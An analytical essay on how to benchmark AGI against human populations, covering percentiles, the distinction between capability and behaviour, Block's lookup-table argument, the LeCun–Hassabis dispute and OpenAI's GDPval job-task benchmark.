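# What humans can do and what they do: how to define a benchmark of general intelligence against human populations

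## What it means to measure a machine against people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Those who use this definition seldom say which people the system is compared with, on which tasks, or how well it has to do. This mattered little while most researchers thought AGI was a long way off. In September 2026, two prominent executives announced that AGI had arrived, and there was no agreed way to check their claim.

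On 3 September OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The following Monday Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI trains its models on, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Huang had already announced AGI once that year, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

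A reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached consequences to the arrival of AGI. Brockman replied that the contract no longer did so and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI does have two written definitions. Its charter describes highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company has written of AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Measuring a system against the first definition would mean testing it on jobs. OpenAI has a benchmark of roughly that kind, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, as TechRepublic noticed.

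The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) appeared a week after the release. The society, which is linked to the field's conference and journal, observed that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It therefore compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The oldest is Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. In the coffee test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

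These tests compare machines with different groups of people. Turing's machine has to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation, Wozniak's has to do what nearly any adult can do in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nilsson's has to match workers who may have trained for years. A system could easily pass the first and fail the other two. The society also had no Astra results for some of the tests. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something its designers cannot explain, it could report only evidence from earlier GPT models.

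The society had a range of benchmark scores, most of them from OpenAI itself: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. It had to distinguish Astra's achievements from those of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalized and verified it. The society pointed out that one system does not necessarily have all the abilities found across several. On the main question, it concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

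Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, argued in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because of the "general" in its name. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed that it is a marketing term, but added that it is useful to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

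### Benchmarks, baselines and percentiles

The scores above are hard to interpret for a simpler reason, which is that they measure the machine only against the test. Few people would get far with the mathematics, while a great many use computers all day. Until somebody gives the same tasks to people, we can't tell whether 72.6% on a test of computer use is a good result, or whether it is worse than 97.6% in mathematics.

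A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A human baseline is how a specified group of people scored on the same tasks. The reference population is the larger group that the baseline should represent, such as all adults or all practising accountants. Researchers can rarely test a whole population, so they test a sample. A percentile shows where one score falls within the group. A score at the 72nd percentile is higher than 72% of the group's scores.

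A machine's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose a benchmark consists of 200 office tasks and a machine completes 130 of them, or 65%. Researchers give the tasks to 100 adults drawn at random, and 72 of them score below 65%. That puts the machine at the 72nd percentile of adults, give or take about nine points because the sample is small. The researchers then test 100 people who do such work for a living, and only 20 score below 65%, which puts the machine at the 20th percentile of that group. The same score is therefore better than most adults' and worse than most professionals'. Reporting only the average human score would hide most of this, because it would leave out the human range, the spread of scores from the weakest person to the strongest.

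Psychologists distinguish two ways of giving a score its meaning. Norm-referenced scoring ranks a person among the others who took the test, while criterion-referenced scoring checks whether the person meets a fixed set of requirements. A driver who ranks 30th out of 100 did better than 70 others, which puts her at the 70th percentile, but her rank doesn't show whether she is safe on the road, because the other 99 may be learners or racing drivers. Passing the driving test does show this, because the examiner holds every candidate to the same requirements. However, a pass doesn't help an employer choose between two applicants who both have one. Her rank can also change when her driving doesn't. If twenty better drivers join the group, she falls to 50th out of 120, but she still meets the requirements of the driving test.

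Definitions of AGI can be norm-referenced or criterion-referenced. "Outperform humans at most economically valuable work" is norm-referenced, since the bar depends on how well humans perform. The coffee test is criterion-referenced, since a machine passes if it makes a pot of coffee. But even a fixed criterion usually rests on a judgement about people, made once when the criterion is set. Someone chose coffee because people can make it, just as licensing authorities set a driving test at a standard that ordinary adults can reach after some lessons.

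Examiners give people tests such as the bar exam because a person who passes can usually do much that the exam doesn't test. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a machine with the same score may not be able to do those untested things. A human baseline therefore supports a comparison only on the tasks tested, and any wider conclusion needs separate evidence.

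### Why people are the reference

People have measured machines against humans for about as long as the field has existed. In 1950 Turing judged the question of whether a machine is intelligent too vague to answer and replaced it with a test. Brockman retells the story in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* and praises Turing for finding an operational definition, one that specifies how to find out whether a machine is intelligent. He also calls AGI "this blurry thing" and recalls that OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a single point in time that everyone would recognise.

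The word "general" was added later. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, some computer scientists thought their colleagues were spending too much effort on single tasks, especially chess, after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. By Mitchell's account, they adopted the term AGI to recover the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines, so the name originally referred to breadth. How well a machine does each task is a separate dimension, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks breadth is what counts and concludes that AGI arrived with those early language models. He and Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay, three years before Brockman and Huang made their claims.

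Most people who define AGI require more than breadth, but how much more is an open question. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, concedes that both dimensions are continuous and that any line across them is somewhat arbitrary, but argues that the human level is a natural place to draw it because of the consequences of reaching it. A system with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes its users more productive. A system that could do almost everything a person does would be closer to an addition to the workforce, and since that work includes AI research, it might speed up the development of its own successors.

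Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first promoted the term, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." This seems right as a statement about intelligence, since there is no reason to think that human intelligence is the upper limit. It is weaker as an objection to Todd, whose argument concerns what happens when an employer can choose between a machine and a person, because the person's level is the one that matters for that choice. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because different problems call for different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, "the human level" is a profile of many levels, and a benchmark that reduces it to one number has to justify doing so.

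There is an alternative that does without people. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave the idea a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of the agent $\pi$ in the environment $\mu$, the sum runs over all computable environments, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $\mu$, so simpler environments weigh more. This measure, known as universal intelligence, places every possible agent on one scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats human-level AGI as one point on a continuum that ends in a theoretical ideal, Universal AI.

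Nobody can calculate this number, however, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general procedure finds $K$. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe devised a practical variant, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments procedurally and adapts to agents of different speeds and levels. Even an exact value would be of little use to most readers. An employer or a regulator wants to know what a system could take over from whom, and a weighting by program length has no particular connection with the tasks they care about. Human performance is a unit that everyone already understands, which is probably why most AGI benchmarks still use it.

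### The choices a benchmark must make

Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, responded to the phrase "generally smarter than humans" in Information Age by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. Anyone who writes a benchmark has to answer these questions.

The first word to define is "can". Walsh was confident that somebody would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. An eight-year-old is able to tidy a bedroom, but on most days she does not. Her behaviour is what she ordinarily does, her capability is what she would achieve now if she tried her best in good conditions, and her latent capability is what she could achieve after lessons she has not yet had. A machine might match her behaviour but fall well short of her capability and latent capability.

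Definitions also differ in which tasks they count. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, and Johnson objects that this leaves out care, ethical judgement and much else that societies don't pay for. Physical tasks have mostly been dropped too. Mitchell recounts that, as robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, definitions of AGI narrowed to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The choice of tasks can determine whether a machine matches people, because machines' abilities are so uneven. Writing some months before Astra, Todd found models superhuman at recalling information and worse than almost anyone at running a project for more than a couple of days.

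Which people should take the test is a separate question from how many of them the machine must beat. Todd thinks beating randomly chosen people is uninteresting, because employers do not hire at random. He prefers the standard in *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind that compares machines with skilled people. *Levels of AGI* sets several thresholds within that group: a machine must reach the 50th percentile to count as "competent" AGI, reach the 90th to count as "expert", and beat everyone to count as superintelligence.

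Testing conditions can change a score as much as any of these factors. One such condition is the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Tools play a similar role for people. A reader replied to Todd that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without them, and better still with a computer algebra program.

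Finally, whoever sets the standard has to decide whether a machine that matches the people of 2026 has passed for good or must be tested again when people have changed. Human baselines drift as people learn, and they will drift again when someone discovers a new technique. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, notes that a teenager who passes a calculus class has done something out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, though this doesn't mean teenagers have become cleverer.

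## Decide whether the standard is what people can do or what they do

Most adults who need to know 47 × 38 use a phone. If a researcher takes the phone away and pays them to work it out in their heads, some will get 1,786 after a minute or so. After three months of lessons, many more would. In a sense, anyone who has learned the schoolbook method can multiply numbers of any length, because the method stays the same and only their memory and patience limit them.

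"What humans do" at mental multiplication could mean their behaviour, their capability or their latent capability. A person who reaches for a phone to multiply two numbers is showing behaviour. Working out the product mentally when offered money shows capability, and learning to do it through lessons would draw on latent capability. "In-principle ability" is what a human mind could do with unlimited memory, time and attention.

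Suppose a benchmark consists of 20 products of two-digit numbers, and a machine without a calculator gets 12 of them right. With made-up figures for people, the comparison might come out like this:

| Reading | Conditions for the average adult | Her correct answers out of 20 | The machine's 12 by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Twenty products come up in daily life, and only those she does in her head count | 2 | Six times as many |
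| Capability | A quiet room, no phone, a reward for each correct answer | 9 | A third more |
| Latent capability | The same room after three months of lessons | 18 | A third fewer |
| In-principle ability | The schoolbook method with unlimited memory and time | 20, and as many with longer numbers | Fewer, with no prospect of catching up |

The machine's maker could truthfully announce that it multiplies better than people, and a critic could truthfully deny it.

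### Competence, performance and effort

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it on a particular occasion. English grammar allows "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but most English speakers stumble over it, though it only repeats a construction ("the cat the dog chased") that they use every day. Chomsky attributes such failures to limits of memory and attention, since the rules of grammar set no limit on the length of a sentence. On this view, someone who loses a carried digit halfway through 47 × 38 still has the competence to multiply, unlike a child who never learned the method.

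Lee Cronbach, who wrote a standard textbook on psychological testing, distinguished tests of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires, from tests of maximum performance, such as exams. The first kind measures behaviour, or what a person usually does, and the second measures capability, or her best. Maximum performance is still performance in Chomsky's sense, because it is a score that somebody achieved on a particular day. A theorist infers competence after setting aside whatever he regards as interference.

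A person's maximum performance can be a poor guide to their typical performance. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared the two in supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items each cashier scanned in a shift and the number of entries she had to void, and maximum performance by her speed and accuracy in short timed observations. The two measures were only weakly related. Sackett later described maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand, using his own basketball as an example. When he concentrates, he makes 7 free throws out of 10. If he once made ten in a row, that would be luck, and his maximum performance would still be 7 out of 10.

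### What it takes to be able to do something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racket and a ball has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs. When she is miles from any court and has no racket, she has only the general ability. Similarly, a sleeping accountant has the general ability to multiply 47 by 38 but not the specific one. Benchmarks are usually about general abilities, but nobody can observe a person exercising one until she has the opportunity, so testers have to provide it.

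The best-known analysis of ability, which goes back at least to David Hume, is conditional:

> S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

This is close to the definition of capability above, and in most cases it gives the right answer. Keith Lehrer described an exception, in which a man has a pathological aversion to small red candies. He would take one if he chose to, so the definition counts him as able to take one, but he can't bring himself to choose. Some people may react to arithmetic like this. A woman might panic at the sight of numbers and never start, even though she would get 47 × 38 right if she did. The testers then have to decide whether to score her blank sheet as zero or leave her out of the baseline.

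The analysis can also imply that people lack abilities they have. When a good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, yet she sinks such putts all the time. Defenders can reply that she lacked only the specific ability to sink the putt on that occasion.

People can also do something by luck without having the ability to do it. Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life but still isn't able to hit it. Kenny also noted that a person can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack on request, without being able to pick a red one on request or a black one on request. Similarly, someone guessing on a multiple-choice test is able to tick one of the four boxes, but not to tick the right one.

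Romy Jaster deals with both kinds of luck by counting successes. In a simplified version of her "success view", a person has an ability if they would succeed often enough, across the relevant situations, when they intend to do the thing. Nine products out of 20, or seven free throws out of ten, is an estimate of such a success rate. Someone still has to choose the threshold and the relevant situations. Lehrer's case also remains awkward for the simplified version, because his man never intends to take a candy. Other philosophers treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, much as a glass is disposed to break when struck. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that this proposal shares some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

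For the author of a benchmark, the most useful idea in this literature may be one that David Lewis introduced and Angelika Kratzer refined. On their account, "can" means "possible, given certain facts", and the context determines which facts. Suppose somebody has stolen Jane's bicycle. Given her balance and her training she can ride a bicycle, and given the theft she can't. The four readings of what humans do differ in the same way:

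- Behaviour takes everything about people as it is, including their motives and their phones.
- Capability keeps their present skills fixed and varies their motives and circumstances.
- Latent capability also varies their training.
- In-principle ability keeps only the basic design of the human mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a worry that this account, as a theory of abilities, wrongly makes Jane's abilities depend on the interests of whoever is talking about her. That dependence is acceptable in a benchmark as long as its author writes down which facts stay fixed.

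### Block's argument that even capability is not enough

Even a perfect measure of what a system can do might not measure intelligence. Ned Block argued this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He improved Turing's test as far as he could, then described an unintelligent machine that would pass the improved version.

He starts with the simplest definition based on the test, that a system is intelligent if and only if it passes. This makes the test infallible by definition, so nobody could ask whether a machine had failed for an irrelevant reason or passed by accident. It is better to define intelligence as a disposition to pass, so that a single result is only evidence of it.

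The human judge is another weakness. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. The word "father", for example, could prompt a stock question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because it sounds like a machine. Block therefore removes the judge. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that somebody can define a "sensible" reply without relying on anyone's impression of intelligence. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody makes.

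His next step is to replace "disposition" with "capacity", for the same reason that one might prefer capability to behaviour. An intelligent being may be paralysed, or may believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. It then has no disposition to reply sensibly, but it is no less intelligent. To a first approximation, Block writes, a disposition is a set of conditionals from inputs $i$ to outputs $o$, while the conditionals for a capacity also mention internal states $s$:

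$$\text{Disposition:}\quad i_1 \rightarrow o_1,\quad i_2 \rightarrow o_2,\ \ldots$$

$$\text{Capacity:}\quad (s_a \text{ and } i_a) \rightarrow o_a,\quad (s_b \text{ and } i_b) \rightarrow o_b,\ \ldots$$

The internal states might include wanting to answer and having working muscles. A paralysed person fails the first set of conditionals but satisfies the second, because she would answer if her muscles worked.

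This definition survives the standard objections to behaviourism. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, so pain doesn't require that disposition. Somebody could hide her intelligence just as thoroughly, but she would still have the capacity. A person who feels no pain can act as if he does, but it is much harder to see how something without intelligence could fake it perfectly in any conversation.

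Block answers with a machine that looks up every reply. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them and stores every one in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It always has a sensible reply, so it has the capacity to converse sensibly. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

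Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He excludes only some kinds of processing, such as his machine's, so Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could be just as intelligent as we are.

A similar machine can be built for multiplication. The 90 two-digit numbers form 8,100 ordered pairs, and a program that stores the product of every pair will score 20 out of 20 without multiplying anything.

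#### Replies to Block

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the conversation machine. Block does the sum himself. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's test takes 100 of them, the number of strings is

$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500},$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

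Daniel Dennett proposed to repair the definition by requiring the system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this condition concerns what happens inside the system, so Dennett has accepted psychologism. It may also be the wrong condition, because people's minds perhaps only postpone such an explosion long enough to get by. If postponing it is sufficient, a compressed version of the machine might qualify too.

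Another objection, which draws on Chomsky, is that under a suitable idealisation people could keep up a conversation of any length, whereas a stored list runs out. Block concedes this, but points out that describing the idealisation requires talking about memory, motivation and language mechanisms, which a behaviourist is not entitled to do. A later paper that reverses his title, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, defends the behavioural view more directly. It argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, and denies that Block has shown the internal processes to be relevant.

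Block's use of "intelligent" seems to match how people already use the word, though some readers will suspect that he has given it a new meaning. He answers them with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Anyone who saw only the moves would think Jones was a genius, and would change their mind on hearing how he did it.

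Block's argument therefore looks strong against a definition of intelligence in terms of capacity, but it has less force against a test that only provides evidence. The products of two-digit numbers fit in a thin booklet, but a table for 20-digit numbers would need about $8.1\times10^{39}$ entries, so a machine that correctly multiplies random 20-digit numbers must be calculating the products somehow. The danger of memorized answers is greatest when the questions come from a small or public set. In 2023, Marcus warned in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that the answers to a benchmark may already be in a model's undisclosed training data. If the questions are new and come from a range too large to store, a high score is good evidence that the machine can handle the rest of the range.

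### The case for each reading

Anyone can observe behaviour, and it is the best guide to effects. An employer considering replacing a clerk with a machine wants to know how many invoices the clerk processes on a normal Tuesday, not how many she could process in her best hour in a laboratory. But behaviour depends on motive and opportunity as well as intelligence. When pocket calculators became cheap, people presumably did less multiplication in their heads, and a machine could have overtaken them at it without improving. The standard can also jump upwards. If the benchmark counts all the answers people get, however they get them, the adult with a phone gets nearly all 20 right and beats the machine that gets 12.

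A machine's ordinary behaviour is also unclear. A language model's behaviour depends on what its users ask, and it may decline requests it could fulfil. If its users mostly want help with email, a record of its behaviour will contain little multiplication.

A standard based on capability fits ordinary speech better, since we say that a sleeping accountant can multiply and that a bored pupil could have done better. It also separates intelligence from effort, because a person's laziness doesn't limit her intelligence. But capability includes what people would do under other conditions, and testers see only what they do during the test. Testers can offer a reward, remove distractions and explain the task, but they can't be sure that a larger reward or a better explanation wouldn't have raised the score. Apart from luck, a measured score is therefore a lower bound on capability, for both people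 and machines.

Measuring latent capability could give a fairer picture of human potential. A machine that multiplies better than untrained adults has beaten people at something most of them never practise, and the made-up figures above show how quickly they might overtake it again. But latent capability has no clear limit. It depends on whether the training lasts three months or thirty years, whether it begins in childhood, and whether it may use methods that no teacher has yet thought of. Block illustrates the problem with a possible world in which surgeons have given Jimmy Carter a womb. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the actual Carter has the capacity to bear children. Block distinguishes the capacities someone has from those they might have had, and latent capability is of the second kind. Fixing the amount of training would make it measurable, since researchers can test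 what adults can do after 40 hours of instruction.

In-principle ability has the same problem in an extreme form, because almost nothing about actual people constrains it. No experiment can supply unlimited memory.

Capability seems the best choice for a claim that a machine matches human intelligence. Unlike behaviour, it leaves out motive, and testers can approximate it, which they can't do for what people might become. Behaviour is more relevant to a claim about jobs or the economy. In either case, the author should apply the same standard to the machine and to people. We learn little from comparing a machine's best result after weeks of tuning with the results of people who had ten minutes and no reason to care.

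### The verbs in actual definitions

Shane Legg's definitions of AGI combine two of the readings. In the 2023 post that Marcus reproduces, Legg asks for a machine that is "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks "that humans can typically do". On the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, he described a machine that can do the cognitive things "people can typically do, possibly more", and he used almost the same wording on Google DeepMind: The Podcast in December 2025. "Can" refers to capability, but "typically" might mean either that a typical person is able to do the task or that people do it on typical occasions. A psychologist who read "typical human performance" in the technical sense would measure behaviour, though Legg more likely means the performance of a typical person. In the multiplication example, the machine would have to beat 2 out of 20 on one interpretation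 and 9 on the other. If the average adult gets fewer than half the products right even when she tries, it is debatable whether people can typically do mental multiplication.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", not systems that can outperform them, which suggests a comparison with what people actually produce at work. Few people who work with figures multiply in their heads, so the machine would be compared with a bookkeeper using a spreadsheet, who gets all 20 products right. Here, what people do sets a higher standard than what they can do unaided, because they have their tools with them at work.

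ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This makes latent capability the standard for both humans and machines. A machine that can't multiply today might still satisfy the definition if it could learn multiplication from as few lessons as a person needs, while a stored table of products would earn it no credit. Researchers can measure how efficiently people learn a particular skill, but "any skill a human can" acquire is harder to test, because it has no clearer limit than latent capability in general.

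In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of AGI on two axes: whether they are based on doing or learning, and their scope, which runs from anything at all to the important things that humans can do. They prefer definitions based on learning because these have an obvious metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. They object that a definition based on doing requires an ever-growing set of benchmarks. This objection seems a little too quick, because anyone who measures learning has to choose tasks for the machine to learn, and that set can grow just as large.

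### LeCun and Hassabis on what minds can do in principle

A public argument in December 2025 centred on the reading that no experiment can test. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search broadly through the tree of possible moves.

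Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from, but his point was about what the architecture allows. He argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that such a system could learn "anything computable" with enough time, memory and data. He answered the chess example by pointing out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, as well as science and the 747.

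Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, continue the argument in the superhuman adaptable intelligence paper. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since an easily written program plays far better. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation if given the resources. Even if brains are, they argue, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

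A short calculation supports the claim about the sliver. Consider tasks in which the input is a string of $n$ ones and zeros and the answer is yes or no. There are $2^n$ possible inputs, and so $2^{2^n}$ different tasks. A system that stores $M$ bits can be in at most $2^M$ states, and so can embody the solutions to at most $2^M$ of these tasks. The share of tasks it could ever solve is therefore at most

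$$\frac{2^{M}}{2^{2^{n}}}=2^{\,M-2^{n}}.$$

Suppose a brain stores $10^{15}$ bits. With inputs 60 binary digits long, $2^n$ is about $1.15\times10^{18}$, and the share of yes-or-no functions on those inputs that the brain can represent is below $2^{-10^{18}}$. The same formula applies to every computer, whatever its memory size, once the inputs are a little longer, so it doesn't show that people are more specialised than machines. It shows that no finite system is universal, which Hassabis had not disputed.

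Hassabis's argument proves less than it seems to for a similar reason. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper, and a patient person with enough paper can follow any program, including the one for multiplying million-digit numbers. A 1980s home computer with enough added memory can do the same. But Hassabis claims that brains can learn anything computable, which takes more than Turing-completeness because discovering a program is harder than following it. His better evidence is that people invented chess, aeroplanes and the schoolbook method of multiplication without having evolved for any of them. This indicates broad, though not unlimited, ability.

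Much of the disagreement is over what to hold fixed. LeCun and his co-authors hold people's memory, time and attention fixed, while Hassabis holds the architecture fixed and lets those resources grow. People can't multiply 20-digit numbers in their heads with the memory they have, but they could if it were unlimited. A benchmark can check only the first of these claims. The paper's own proposal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, could learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and to fill gaps where humans are incapable. Testing a machine against this standard would first require deciding whether "can do" covers what people manage now or what they might manage after training.

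## Choose tasks from what people do or from what they are able to do

People's skill at mental multiplication matters to a benchmark only if its author includes that task. She can draw up an activity list by recording what people spend their time on, at work or at home, and choosing tasks from that record. Or she can draw up an ability list by starting from a theory of what the human mind can do and writing tests for each ability, including those most people seldom use. An activity list would contain a lot of email and hardly any algebra, while an ability list would include algebra because people can learn it, whether or not they ever need it.

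A benchmark designer who chooses tasks from a list of everyday activities can still measure what people are able to do, rather than what they usually do. For example, people fill in tax forms, and testers can measure how well they do it in a quiet room with a reward for accuracy.

### Jobs as a list of tasks

Nils Nilsson's employment test uses jobs as its list of activities. He proposed in 2005, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length, to measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. His examples include paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and asked what else they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things."

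*What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests writing a vocational exam for each job, like the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence, but acknowledges that probably nobody could pass a long list of them. No single person does every job, so Nilsson's test compares a machine with the whole workforce.

The "fraction of jobs" also depends on whether one counts occupations, workers or wages. Suppose a town has 60 shop assistants, 30 cleaners and 10 professionals who each have a different occupation. A machine that can do only the professional jobs covers 10 of the 12 occupations, or 83%, but the work of 10% of the workers. If each professional earns three times as much as a shop assistant or cleaner, it covers 25% of wages.

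### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* applies the same idea to office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each they took up to five occupations with the highest total wages, provided that people do most of the work on a computer. They checked this using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, by having a language model classify every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital.

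This gave them 44 occupations. They then recruited people with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each occupation has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320, so wages determine which occupations are included but not how much each one counts. A task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the product a professional made in response. In one, an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a five-piece touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

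For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked the professional's product against a model's, with both unlabeled. Each comparison took almost two hours on average. The graders could sometimes guess where a product came from, because Grok's products occasionally included its name. Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so a score depends partly on who did the grading.

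In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 came top, winning or tying in 47.6% of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. This measure slightly overstates how well the models do against people because it counts every tie in the model's favour. If a tenth of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers will each score 55% rather than 50%, though GPT-5.5 is well above that level too.

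Later scores are harder to compare with people. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company replaced the percentage with a rating from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA compares models' products with one another, and an early version used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The results become Elo ratings, as in chess. A model rated $d$ points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to

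$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points, on a scale that fixes another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude's work should therefore beat that model's about 82% of the time, but the rating doesn't show how often it would beat an accountant's. The previous version of the benchmark anchored its scale to professionals' work, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

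A model can also improve on one list of tasks and get worse on another. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 points lower than its predecessor on GDPval-AA but scored six points higher on Artificial Analysis's broader index of tests. With a 45-point gap, the older model should win about 56% of comparisons between the two.

### What people do that the list leaves out

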